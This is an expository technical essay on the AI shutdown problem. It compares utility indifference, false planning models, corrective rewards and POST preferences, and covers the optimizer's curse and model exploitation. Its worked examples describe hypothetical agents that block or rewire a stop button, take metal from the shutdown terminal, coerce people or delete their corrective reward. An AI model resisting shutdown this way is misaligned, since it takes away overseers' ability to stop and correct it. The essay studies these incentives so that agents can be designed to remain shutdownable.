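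Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding such a system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the reader's original opinions. Pandas then score 0.66 and cats 0.97, so the system shows cats. The diagram still has an arrow from the posts to the reader's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward.

That arrow matters if panda links start with a 55 per cent chance of a click. The redesigned system predicts 1.16 clicks for pandas and 0.97 for cats, so it shows pandas. More than half of its readers open the first post and come to love pandas, and the average number of clicks is 2.75. The system has no incentive to change anybody's opinions but changes them as a side effect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues say that their definition excludes such side effects. If every available post changed people's opinions, no reward function could stop the feed from influencing its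 readers.

The redesign also needs predictions that leave out the effect of earlier posts. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest training the prediction model on how many clicks each post gets when it appears by itself. A model trained on ordinary browsing could fail to leave out that effect. Suppose panda posts also teach readers facts about pandas, and the designer holds readers' opinions at their original level but lets their knowledge change. In the training data, the readers who know the facts also love pandas. The model may therefore attribute their clicks to knowledge, keep predicting many clicks for panda posts, and leave the system with much the same reason to show those posts.

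An agent that is indifferent to a signal may still have a use for the object that carries the signal. Holtman's terminal agent gains nothing by changing the terminal's signal, but it could make paperclips out of the terminal's metal or use its parts for repairs. The planning model treats the metal as part of the ordinary environment, so the agent can still gain value by using it. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping metal and parts that are easier to obtain nearby. The designer has to do this in the actual world, because the agent learns that part of its planning model by observation. The agent might also gain value by coercing people.

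### Three ways to take a press out of the model

The instruction "Plan as if nobody will stop you" is ambiguous. A designer can implement it by editing the planning model in different ways, such as *conditioning* on the stop button not being pressed, *intervening* to prevent the press, or *cutting the effects* of the press. These edits can lead to different actions.

Conditioning treats the absence of a press as a piece of news. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use it to define *effective disbelief*, in which an agent behaves as if some event $Z$ could never happen. The agent crosses out every history in which $Z$ happens and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. The value of a policy becomes

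$$V_{\neg Z}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_h R(h)\,I_{\neg Z}(h)\,P(h\mid\pi)}{\sum_h I_{\neg Z}(h)\,P(h\mid\pi)},$$

where $h$ runs over complete histories and $I_{\neg Z}(h)$ is 1 if $Z$ doesn't happen in $h$ and 0 if it does. Armstrong and O'Rourke require $Z$ to be *unriggable*, which means that the agent's policy can't change its probability.

An intervention sets the button to "not pressed" directly, which gives the agent no evidence about the causes of a press. If the designer instead removes the effects of a press, people in the planning model press the button as often as before, but pressing it no longer stops the agent.

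Suppose a warehouse machine can drive down an aisle or wait. A supervisor is in the aisle with probability 0.6, and presses the stop button exactly when there. The press takes effect only after the trip, too late to prevent an accident. Driving through gains 1 and costs 50 if someone is there. Waiting is worth 0. The true value of driving is

$$1-0.6\times 50=-29.$$

| Planning model | Chance of a press | Chance that someone is in the aisle | Model value of driving | Action |
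|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.6 | 0.6 | −29 | Wait |
| Condition on no press | 0 | 0 | +1 | Drive |
| Intervene so that there is no press | 0 | 0.6 | −29 | Wait |
| Cut the effects of the press | 0.6 | 0.6 | −29 | Wait |

If nobody presses the button, nobody can be in the aisle. A machine that conditions on no press therefore plans for an empty aisle and drives. If its model instead sets "no press" by intervention, or cuts the effects of the press, the supervisor is as likely to be in the aisle as before, and the machine waits.

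The press in this example is unriggable, because its probability is 0.6 whatever the machine does. So Armstrong and O'Rourke's requirement doesn't prevent the accident. The machine is more likely to drive when the supervisor is more reliable. If the supervisor presses 95 per cent of the time when in the aisle, there is still a 7 per cent chance that someone is there after no press, and the machine waits. At 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent, and the machine drives.

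Conditioning on an event is safer when the event is not evidence about anything else that matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a robot that gives wristbands to concert-goers who look old enough to drink and later earns rewards by serving drinks to people who wear them. A human checks a random 1 per cent of visitors, corrects any mistake and penalises the robot for it. The robot does best by giving everybody a wristband, which earns an average of 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.5 if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough. If it conditions on the human checking everyone, it gives wristbands and drinks only to visitors it believes to be adults. Because the human picks visitors at random, assuming a check will happen does not distort the robot's beliefs about anyone's age.

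Intervening and cutting effects give the same result in the aisle, but they can also come apart. Go back to the three-round agent, and suppose that a press also interrupts its supply of material, so that even a running agent could make only 1 unit a round. If the designer cuts only the effect on the agent's own operation, working is worth

$$10+0.4\times 20+0.6\times 2=19.2.$$

Blocking is worth 20, so the agent has a reason to block the button again. The designer has left a path to value that runs through the supply. An intervention breaks both paths because the press never happens in the planning model, and working is then worth 30.

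But an intervention removes all the later effects of a press from the model, including any that the agent ought to know about. If a press in the warehouse also brought colleagues running into the aisle during the trip, a machine whose model contained no presses would not expect them. It would still expect them if its designer had cut only the press's effect on the machine's own operation.

Shutdown proposals can also use several false assumptions at once. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an agent made of many subagents, each of which plans as if a different sequence of instructions will come from the agent's control interface.

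The planning model of Holtman's interlock agent leaves out the effects of the button press. In a machine that learns, this edit is easier to make than intervening on the press itself. The designer writes the stop mode as part of the program, and so can leave it out of the planning diagram. To intervene on the press, the designer would have to find the button among the variables of a prediction function that the agent has learned.

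## Is planning in a false model the same as having different goals?

The agent in the stop-button example works in round 1 because pressing the button has no effect in its planning model. Someone who saw only its behaviour could instead think that the agent knows what the button does and doesn't mind being stopped. A false belief and an unusual preference can produce the same choices. Economists ran into this problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept.

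### Probability times utility

Because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, we can change the probabilities and make up for it in the utilities. Let $f(s)$ be the prize that an option gives in state $s$. For any two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ that are positive in every state,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right].$$

An agent with beliefs $p$ and utilities $u$ ranks every option exactly as an agent with beliefs $q$ and the utilities in brackets does. The second agent's utility is *state-dependent*, meaning the same prize is worth more to it in some states than in others.

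Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the example of a person who is indifferent between winning $x$ if an event happens and $y$ if it doesn't, and winning $y$ if it happens and $x$ if it doesn't, for all prizes $x$ and $y$. These preferences fit a probability of 1/2 for the event if each prize is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. They fit a probability of 1/3 equally well if every prize is worth twice as much to the person when the event happens.

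Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explained such cases in 1990 with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the event. Suppose a person cares only about dollars and thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. A euro buys one dollar if the event happens and two if it doesn't. A ticket that pays a euro if the event happens is then worth half as much to the person as one that pays a euro if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a euro always has the same value will infer that the person gives the event a probability of 1/3. The convertible in Savage's example was worth more in a sunny summer, which distorted Jones's apparent probabilities in the same way.

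Savage's axioms do not remove the ambiguity, because they guarantee only that some utility function that is the same in every state will fit a person's choices, not that this function describes what the person values. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) quotes a letter in which Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that he was willing to live with this problem "until something better comes along".

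Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs \$10,000 and pays \$100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. If money is worth twice as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, she must think the chance is about 82 per cent. Both accounts predict her insurance choices equally well, but anyone who wants to know how likely she thinks recovery is has to find out which account is right.

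### Evidence beyond ordinary bets

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, proposed also asking people what they would choose if they were given the probabilities. For example, a football fan may know whether he would go to the stadium or watch the game on television if the forecast gave a 15 per cent chance of rain. Because the probability is given, his answer doesn't depend on his own beliefs about the weather. With enough such answers, we can work out how much he values each prize in each state. Suppose they show that money is worth twice as much to him in the rain as in the sun, but in ordinary bets he is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it's sunny. He must then think rain is half as likely as sun, which gives it a probability of 1/3.

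The method also requires comparing lotteries with different chances of rain. In the extreme case, the fan must compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with watching at home while the sun shines. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, objects that these comparisons do not correspond to any choice, because people choose using the beliefs they have and never choose between sets of beliefs. The objection is weaker for a computer program whose designer can give the planner different probabilities and look at the results.

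Tsakas keeps to ordinary bets but adds a second uncertain fact, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose the husband joins a trial in which he has a 50 per cent chance of getting a new drug rather than a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received. Bets about the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't, can therefore reveal her beliefs without distortion from her feelings about his health.

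Say these bets show that she would put the chance that he had received the drug at 0.8 if he recovered and at 0.4 if he did not. Let $r$ be her overall probability of recovery. Since she knows that the chance of receiving the drug is 0.5,

$$0.8\,r+0.4\,(1-r)=0.5,$$

so $r=0.25$. The probability that he recovers on the placebo is then $0.25\times 0.2=0.05$. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.10, the chance of recovery she would have given him without the trial.

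The calculation assumes that she accepts the 50 per cent figure, that the placebo would not change her view of his chances, and that she has no other reason to care about the drug. Ordinary choices cannot test any of these assumptions. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which also replaces one untestable assumption with another that is easier to defend. Given these assumptions, we can use bets to check whether she thinks the drug makes a difference, which is the remaining condition.

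### Treating an event as impossible

Aumann's letters to Savage contained a harder case, which Baccelli develops in several versions. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In one version, he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, but her death would devastate him so much that money would no longer matter to him. He would therefore trade any payment he would get if she dies for the smallest payment if she lives, so he bets exactly as he would if he were certain that she will live.

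Karni and Schmeidler noticed that a person may ignore what happens in a state either because they think the state is impossible or because they value every prize in it equally. Their hypothetical questions can identify somebody who would care about the prizes if the state were likely. But if Smith says that money would be worthless to him even if his wife's death were certain, his answers fit any probability of her death below 1. Tsakas's proxy doesn't help either, because it requires bets that count only if she dies, and Smith doesn't care about those.

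Armstrong and O'Rourke use this ambiguity to design agents. An agent with effective disbelief in an event $Z$ plans with only the histories in which $Z$ doesn't happen. By their Theorem 13, a designer can get the same behaviour from an agent with true beliefs by giving it a constant utility $c$ whenever $Z$ happens. This works only if $Z$ is unriggable, meaning that the agent's policy doesn't affect the probability of $Z$.

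To see why, let $z$ be the probability of $Z$, and suppose it is less than 1. Histories in which $Z$ happens contribute $c$ times their total probability, which is $zc$. The remaining histories contribute their ordinary rewards. Their total probability is $1-z$ and their average reward is $V_{\neg Z}(\pi)$, the value that the disbelieving agent gives to the policy. The agent with true beliefs therefore values a policy at

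$$V(\pi)=zc+(1-z)\,V_{\neg Z}(\pi).$$

The policy affects only the last factor, so the policy with the highest $V_{\neg Z}$ also has the highest $V$, whatever the value of $c$. The same holds after the agent has seen part of a history, so the two agents continue to agree on which policy is best as evidence comes in, as long as $Z$ remains less than certain.

A coin toss illustrates the equivalence. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will risk 100 units on tails to win 1. An agent that thinks the coin is fair, but receives the same total whenever it lands heads regardless of its bets, will make the same bet. It gains 1 unit on tails, and losing the bet on heads doesn't change its total.

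The equivalence also helps explain the warehouse accident. The machine that planned as if no press would happen drove down the aisle because no press implied that the supervisor was absent. By Theorem 13, a machine that correctly assigns probability 0.6 to the supervisor being there will also drive if its total utility is the same constant after every press. Accidents happen only in histories with a press, so this machine predicts the danger correctly but gives it no weight. A designer who would never write down such a goal might still accept the instruction to assume no press, although both lead to the same accident.

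### When the agent can influence the event

In the three-round example, the agent can influence the event because blocking the button prevents the press. If every history with a press has a total reward of $c$, working is worth $12+0.6\,c$ and blocking is worth 20, as in the earlier calculation of shutdown rewards. The disbelieving agent considers only histories without a press, so it values working at 30 and blocking at 20.

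| Total after a press | Value of working | Value of blocking | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 20 | To block the button |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | To work, with no interest in the press |
| 50 | 42 | 20 | To work, and to be stopped |

The agent has the same values as the disbelieving agent only at $c=30$. The constant now matters because the probability of a press is 0.6 if the agent works and 0 if it blocks, so changing $c$ changes the value of working but not the value of blocking.

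An agent's influence over an event can help an observer work out what the agent believes. If the agent can't affect the event, its choices won't show whether it disbelieves the event or gets a constant payoff from it. But if it gives something up to prevent the event or bring it about, it shows that it doesn't simply disbelieve it. In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze proposed using people's influence on events to identify their beliefs. Experimenters are usually advised to avoid such influence, because it can make bets misleading. For example, an archer who will win \$100 if he misses the target can miss on purpose, so his willingness to take that bet is little evidence of his aim.

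Baccelli's 2019 paper shows that this works if the agent's options lead it to bring about $n$ linearly independent sets of probabilities, where $n$ is the number of states. With two states, two different sets are enough, such as a 0.6 probability of a press under one option and 0.1 under another. The result assumes that every way of exerting influence has the same disutility for the agent, and that the utility of a prize in a given state doesn't depend on which option the agent chose. Baccelli also shows that, unlike ordinary expected-utility maximisers, people who judge each option by the least favourable of several probability estimates can reveal those estimates without influencing the states.

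### Compensating the agent for a press

A fixed payment of 30 worked in the table because 30 was what the agent would have made without a press. We can see the general pattern by writing $z_\pi$ for the probability of a press under policy $\pi$ and rearranging the earlier formula:

$$V(\pi)=V_{\neg Z}(\pi)+z_\pi\,\big[c-V_{\neg Z}(\pi)\big].$$

The policy's effect on the press doesn't matter when the bracket is zero. For the bracket to be zero under every policy, the payment must change with the policy.

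Suppose the agent discovers a method that makes nothing in round 1 and 16 units in each later round, 32 in all. It also finds a way to block the button while using this method, which reduces the total to 31. The disbelieving agent prefers 32 to 31, so it leaves the button alone. An agent that receives a fixed payment of 30 after a press values the new method at $0.4\times 32+0.6\times 30=30.8$ without blocking and 31 with it, so it blocks the button. If the payment rises to 32, it no longer has a reason to block.

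*Utility indifference* adjusts the payment automatically. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that purely maximises one utility function before a change and another one afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, the agent receives a *corrective reward* just after the switch from a reward function $R$ to a new one $R'$:

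$$C=V^*(R)-V(R').$$

$V^*(R)$ is the most the agent could have expected under the old function, and $V(R')$ is what it expects under the new one. Before the change, the agent expects $V(R')+C$, which equals $V^*(R)$, so it plans as if the old function will stay. After the change, it has already received $C$ and can only pursue $R'$.

In the three-round example, the agent would have made 20 more units if nobody had pressed. If the new function gives it nothing for standing still, $C$ is 20. If the function gives it 1 for each of the two remaining rounds, $C$ is 18. In both cases a press leaves the total at 30.

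The compensation has to match the agent's expectations, even when they are wrong. Suppose the agent believes it can make 15 units a round, but its designer knows the true figure is 10 and so pays 20 after a press. The agent expects 45 units without a press and 35 with one, so it would give up to 6 units to prevent a press with probability 0.6. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require all such calculations to use the agent's estimate of the world.

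Another weakness of the corrective reward is that the agent has no reason to preserve it, because an agent that deleted the reward from its own program would expect neither a gain nor a loss. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full $V(R')$. This gives the agent a small reason to keep the reward, but also a small reason to want the press. If standing still is worth 2 and the designer subtracts 1 per cent less, a press is worth 0.02 more than no press.

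"What the agent would have made without the press" is also ambiguous. *All the indifference designs*, a survey of such proposals by one of their inventors, describes an early version that used rare cases in which people press the button and it fails. People who have pressed a button that failed may behave very differently from people who never wanted to press it. If the operators would respond by cutting the power, the agent would make nothing more in those cases, and its compensation would be 0 instead of 20. Working would again be worth 18, and the agent would block the button. Holtman's interlock agent could have the same problem if its prediction function predicted how operators respond to a failed press.

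Compensation also avoids the limits of Drèze's method. The value of a press to the compensated agent isn't fixed, because the payment for it depends on what the agent has done so far. Baccelli has to rule out utilities that depend on the chosen option in this way, and he doubts that they have any clear interpretation. He notes that unless they are ruled out, the identification problem returns for each option separately. The corrective reward is at least one example of such a utility that can be interpreted, and a designer would have a practical reason to build it.

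### Every policy maximises something

Holtman claims that his 2020 agent, which had a balancing term in its rewards, behaves exactly like his terminal agent, which plans as if the present reward function will stay in force. If so, one can describe the same agent as having either a false model of the future and a simple goal, or a true model and a more complicated goal.

This doesn't show that the agent "really" wants the goal in the second description. Holtman points out that any policy maximises some reward function, and Armstrong likewise says that one can model any decision-making agent as maximising a utility function, though perhaps a very complicated one. For any policy, one such reward function gives the agent 1 whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, so the policy earns the highest possible reward in every model, true or false. A thermostat maximises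 a function of this kind, and so does a machine that follows a fixed list of randomly chosen actions.

Describing an agent by its goals is therefore informative only if the description is simpler than a list of the agent's actions or predicts something the list leaves out. The balancing term meets this condition because a designer can calculate it for situations the agent has never met. The false planning model meets it too. The difference between them is partly one of notation, much as one can read probabilities as degrees of caring about different possible worlds.

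### Preferences that ignore when shutdown comes

Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) changes the agent's preferences and leaves its beliefs true. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it is shut down. Such an agent may prefer making 30 units in three rounds to making 20 in three rounds, but it has no preference between any trajectory that ends after round 1 and any that ends after round 3. This differs from ordinary indifference because adding a unit to one of the two trajectories still doesn't make the agent prefer it.

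Thornley proves that POST, together with further conditions on how the agent handles gambles, implies a property he calls *Neutrality+*. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different trajectory lengths. It compares options by what they would give it at each length, as if it could not affect how long it will run.

Suppose that blocking the button fails once in a thousand tries, so the agent may run for one round or three whatever it does. If it runs for three rounds, working makes 30 units and blocking makes 20. If the operators stop it after round 1, working makes 10 and blocking makes nothing. Working is better in both cases, so the agent works even if it knows that blocking would cut the chance of an early shutdown from 0.6 to almost nothing. Nobody has to estimate a compensating payment to get this result.

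Ignoring these probabilities may cause a problem that *All the indifference designs* finds in agents that treat the probability of a press as fixed. Such an agent will make a press much rarer if doing so also makes the histories with a press much better, because it doesn't account for their lower probability. Suppose the three-round agent can spend round 1 rewiring the button so that it works only after a lottery ticket has won 1,000 units. If the agent gives equal weight to the two lengths, working is worth $\tfrac12\times 30+\tfrac12\times 10=20$ and rewiring is worth about $\tfrac12\times 20+\tfrac12\times 1000=510$. The agent therefore almost disables the button, even though it has no interest in avoiding shutdown. Taken literally, Neutrality+ appears to allow the same behaviour.

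Holtman's interlock agent has no use for the rewiring, since a press never affects its utility in the planning model.

### The same behaviour until the options change

Four of the designs give working a value of 30 and blocking a value of 20, so they behave identically in the original example. Now suppose each agent can take a bet that costs 3 units and returns 4 if the operators don't press the button. The operators press six times in ten, so the bet loses 1.4 units on average.

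| Agent | Value of working without the bet | Value of working with the bet | Takes the bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that no press will happen | 30 | 31 | Yes |
| True model, total fixed at 30 after a press | 30 | 30.4 | Yes |
| Model in which pressing has no effect | 30 | 28.6 | No |
| True model, compensated for lost production | 30 | 28.6 | No |

The last two agents refuse the bet because they still use the true probability of a press and still care about units lost through betting. The first two would accept bets at almost any odds. None of the four blocks the button to win the bet, because that would bring at most 21. In this case, whether an agent bets well depends on whether the edit removes only the cost of being stopped or also everything else that happens along with a press, not on whether the agent has a false model or unusual goals.

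The designs also behave differently after a press. The agent that assumed no press was planning only for histories that are now impossible, and its formula divides by zero. The agent with the fixed total gets 30 whatever it does next, so it has no reason to prefer any action. Neither will reliably stand still unless its designer adds a separate mechanism. The compensated agent pursues its new reward function, and Holtman's interlock agent enters its stop mode.

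The two also differ when the agent learns. If production rises to 15 units a round, the agent with the false model uses the new figure in its next plan, whereas a fixed payment of 30 would be 15 units too low. A designer could also make an agent ignore the button by setting its stored probability of a press to 0, but ordinary updating can never raise a probability of 0, so that agent would be unable to report how often its operators press the button. Holtman's agent can still learn and report this.

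The two kinds of agent also look different to a designer who inspects them. In Holtman's agent, the change is an arrow missing from the planning diagram, and the prediction function is still as accurate as the agent can make it. In a compensated agent, the change is a number computed inside the rewards, and someone has to check that computation to know whether the agent will resist a button press.

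*Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni, 2002) shows what can go wrong for someone who chooses the wrong description of an agent's beliefs and values. A concert producer hires an advertising agent. Demand may be low, moderate or high, bringing in \$30, \$100 or \$200. A narrow campaign leaves all three possible, and the agent thinks them equally likely. A wide campaign rules out low demand but takes more effort. The agent is envious and values money more when the producer earns less. The producer can't see this, so she infers from his bets that he gives low demand a probability of 1/2, when he gives it 1/3.

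She offers \$16 if demand is moderate or high and nothing if it is low, and expects this to be just enough to make him run the wide campaign. She calculates that both campaigns are worth 1 to him, but he values the narrow one at 2.33 and the wide one at 2, so he takes the contract and runs the narrow campaign. She expected to keep \$134 on average but keeps about \$99. Even a flat payment of \$1 for the narrow campaign would have left her with \$109.

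Her description had predicted all his bets on demand correctly. It failed when the contract gave him a reason to change the probabilities himself.

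## How much does the agent lose in the actual world?

The concert producer kept about \$35 less than she expected, but only about \$10 less than the flat payment would have left her.

An agent that plans in a false model can fall short in the same two ways. Its *disappointment* is the difference between what it expected and what it gets on average, and its *loss* is the difference between the best it could have got and what it gets:

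$$V_M(\pi^*)-V_W(\pi^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi V_W(\pi)-V_W(\pi^*).$$

For the stop-button agent with the false model, these were 12 units and 2 units.

### How small errors add up

In 2002 Kearns and Singh proved the *simulation lemma*, which limits how far a policy's model value can be from its world value. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model's rewards are wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$. Suppose also that in every situation the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon_T$ in *L1 distance*, which is the sum of the differences over all possible next states. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the model has 0.605 and 0.395, the L1 distance is 0.01. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma in this form:

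$$|V_M(\pi)-V_W(\pi)|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To derive it, let $D$ be the largest gap between the two values from any starting state. In the first round the reward can be wrong by $\epsilon_R$. The model also puts up to $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states. No state is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this mistake costs at most $\epsilon_T/2$ times that amount, discounted by one round. From the next state onwards there is again a gap of at most $D$, also discounted. Therefore

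$$D\le\epsilon_R+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}+\gamma D,$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the rewards are exact and the L1 distance is 0.01. The most any policy can earn is 100. In each round the model misplaces half a per cent of the probability, which can reduce the agent's return by up to 0.495. Over an *effective horizon* of $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ rounds, the loss can reach 49.5, or about half of the maximum. An error of 0.01 in the rewards would add only 1 to the loss. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also says that wrong rewards matter less, because the harm from wrong probabilities grows with the square of the effective horizon.

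The bound quickly becomes uninformative as the L1 distance or the discount factor increases. If the distance doubles to 0.02, the bound allows a gap of 99 when no policy can earn more than 100. If the distance stays at 0.01 but the discount factor is 0.999, the bound allows a gap of 4,995 when no policy can earn more than 1,000.

Lobel and Parr found where the derivation exaggerates. It lets the model misplace a fresh half per cent of the probability in every round, which after 200 rounds comes to all of it. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. At least 99.5 per cent of the overlap survives each round, so after 200 rounds at least 37 per cent is left. If the model's rewards are exact, the largest possible gap is then

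$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)\,\big[2(1-\gamma)+\gamma\,\epsilon_T\big]},$$

which is about 33.1 in the example instead of 49.5.

No general bound can be lower than this one, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 in every round, but its model includes a 0.5 per cent chance per round of permanently entering a state with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is 100 in the world and 66.9 in the model. With a discount factor of 0.999, even this bound allows a gap of 833 out of 1,000.

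The agent's loss can be up to twice the gap, since the model may overrate the policy the agent chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the improved bound to work out how far ahead an agent can safely plan. With an L1 distance of 0.01, an effective horizon of about 15 rounds guarantees that no policy beats another by more than 1 unit in the model while losing to it by more than 1 unit in the world. A designer who doesn't trust the model therefore has a reason to shorten the agent's horizon, separate from computing time and Holtman's safety arguments.

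All these results assume that the model's error is small in every situation, including those the agent has never encountered. A second version of the lemma in the 2022 survey has one term for the model's error and another for the difference between the agent's policy and the policy that collected the data. The second term can be large for a planner, because a search for better policies usually leads away from the one that collected the data.

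### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The simulation lemma applies equally to every policy, but the agent carries out the one with the highest model value, and a policy can rank highest because the model overestimates its value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in business decisions. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who always recommends the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

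*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the curse that doesn't require normal errors or equal options. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than that option's true value. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so on average the chosen option's estimate is no lower than its true value.

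In the example, the disappointed analyst loses nothing because all three options are equally good. The analyst can lose only if there is a better option to pass up, such as one known to be worth exactly 0.5. The analyst rejects that option whenever an uncertain one looks better, which happens more often when there are more uncertain options.

| Uncertain options, all worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate | Chance of rejecting the sure 0.5 | Average loss |
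|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 97.5% | 0.49 |

The highest estimate keeps rising as the number of options grows, but more and more slowly. It averages about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000. A planning program may compare hundreds of plans before each action.

Real differences between the options reduce the bias. When three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time. The average disappointment in this case is 0.54, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). Their original paper reported 0.22 because of an error in their simulation, and so overstated how much the differences reduce the bias.

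Errors that the options share also reduce this bias. Suppose two equally good options are each overrated or underrated by 1 with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the higher estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same, the average bias is zero. A model that overrates every plan by the same amount makes the agent expect too much but doesn't affect its choice.

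Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what one would have expected of such an option before the analysis. If true values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the corrected value is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\times\text{estimate}.$$

If one plan has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, its estimate shrinks to 0.6. A plan with an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6, so it now ranks higher. When all the errors are equally large, shrinking the estimates doesn't change the order of the plans, but it still helps the agent decide whether the best uncertain plan is better than an option whose value is certain.

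With the right prior, the average disappointment is zero however many plans the agent compares. Plans with a corrected value of 1 are worth 1 on average, even when the agent picks them for having the highest corrected value. Ben-Haim asks where the prior is supposed to come from. If the analyst assumes the true values have a spread of 1 when all three options are worth 0, shrinking the estimates only halves the disappointment, to about 0.42.

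### Planners that exploit their models

Machine learning researchers call it *model exploitation* when an agent finds behaviour that does well in its model because of an error in the model, but does badly in the world. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the phrase became established after 2018, although engineers had known about the problem since the 1990s. The paper proves that model exploitation is hard to rule out. Suppose an agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, and its model doesn't value all policies equally. Then the model and the world either rank all policies in the same order or rank some pair in opposite orders. This holds even among policies that are nearly the best. But the theorem shows only that such a pair exists. The agent might never choose the policy that is worse in the world, and the difference might be tiny, so we need measurements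 to know how much planners lose in practice.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured the loss for simulated robots. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it generates 256 variations on that policy's next 20 actions, scores them, averages them with more weight on those with higher scores, and takes the first action of the result. The planner predicts the robot's movements with the true simulator, but its scores come from a reward model trained on people's judgments of which of two clips is better. Any failure that a perfect reward model would have avoided is therefore due to wrong rewards.

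On a drawer-opening task, the imitating policy succeeded in 10 of 10 runs. With a reward model trained on 300 pairs labelled by one of the researchers, the gentlest search, which barely favours high scores, opened the drawer in 20 of 20 runs, but harder search never opened it. On a simulated running robot, harder search raised the true return from 884 to 980 when the planner used the true reward, but lowered it from 480 to 262 when the planner used a reward model trained on crowd workers' labels. The largest drop on any task was 76 per cent.

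Testing the reward models on fresh labels would have given little warning, since the models agreed with 75 to 97 per cent of them. More training data helped unevenly. With 2,000 computer-generated labels, hard search became safe on the drawer task, but on a plate-sliding task hard search still cut the return from 977 to 319.

Comparing more plans can make matters worse. In another test, Bakshi and Bose simply took the best-scoring of several sampled actions, and from 16 samples upwards this did worse than taking a single noisy action. They also derived a worst case. If the planner knows only that the scorer's errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ across $N$ plans, the gain it can guarantee by taking the top plan is that plan's lead over the average score, minus

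$$\sigma\sqrt{N-1}.$$

With 256 plans the square root is about 16, while the highest of 256 normally distributed scores is only about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. An error one fifth as large as the spread of the scores is therefore enough to remove the guarantee. Real errors are seldom arranged this badly, but the calculation explains why more search isn't automatically safer. The safest remedy tested uses 100 ranked pairs of the planner's proposals to decide how hard to search. On the drawer and plate tasks, it kept 86 to 94 per cent of the return of the imitating policy that the planner started from, so it prevented disasters but didn't improve on that policy.

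Planners that use a learned model of the world have also done badly when they never check its predictions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead, saw only the first observation and then continued from its own predicted states succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes. Looking thirty steps ahead raised this to 36 per cent. Keeping the five-step horizon but observing the real outcome after every step raised it only to 30 per cent. New observations corrected the planner's starting point, but a five-step plan still gave little guidance towards a distant target.

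In other studies, the loss is small or has another cause. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns on the one task where it measured this, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that all of them expected about 2 units more than they received, rising to about 2.5 at longer horizons, which it attributes to a value estimate that was optimistic by design. Planners that used the model's gradients to improve their plans were hardly more optimistic than those that sampled at random, although they might be expected to find the model's flaws faster.

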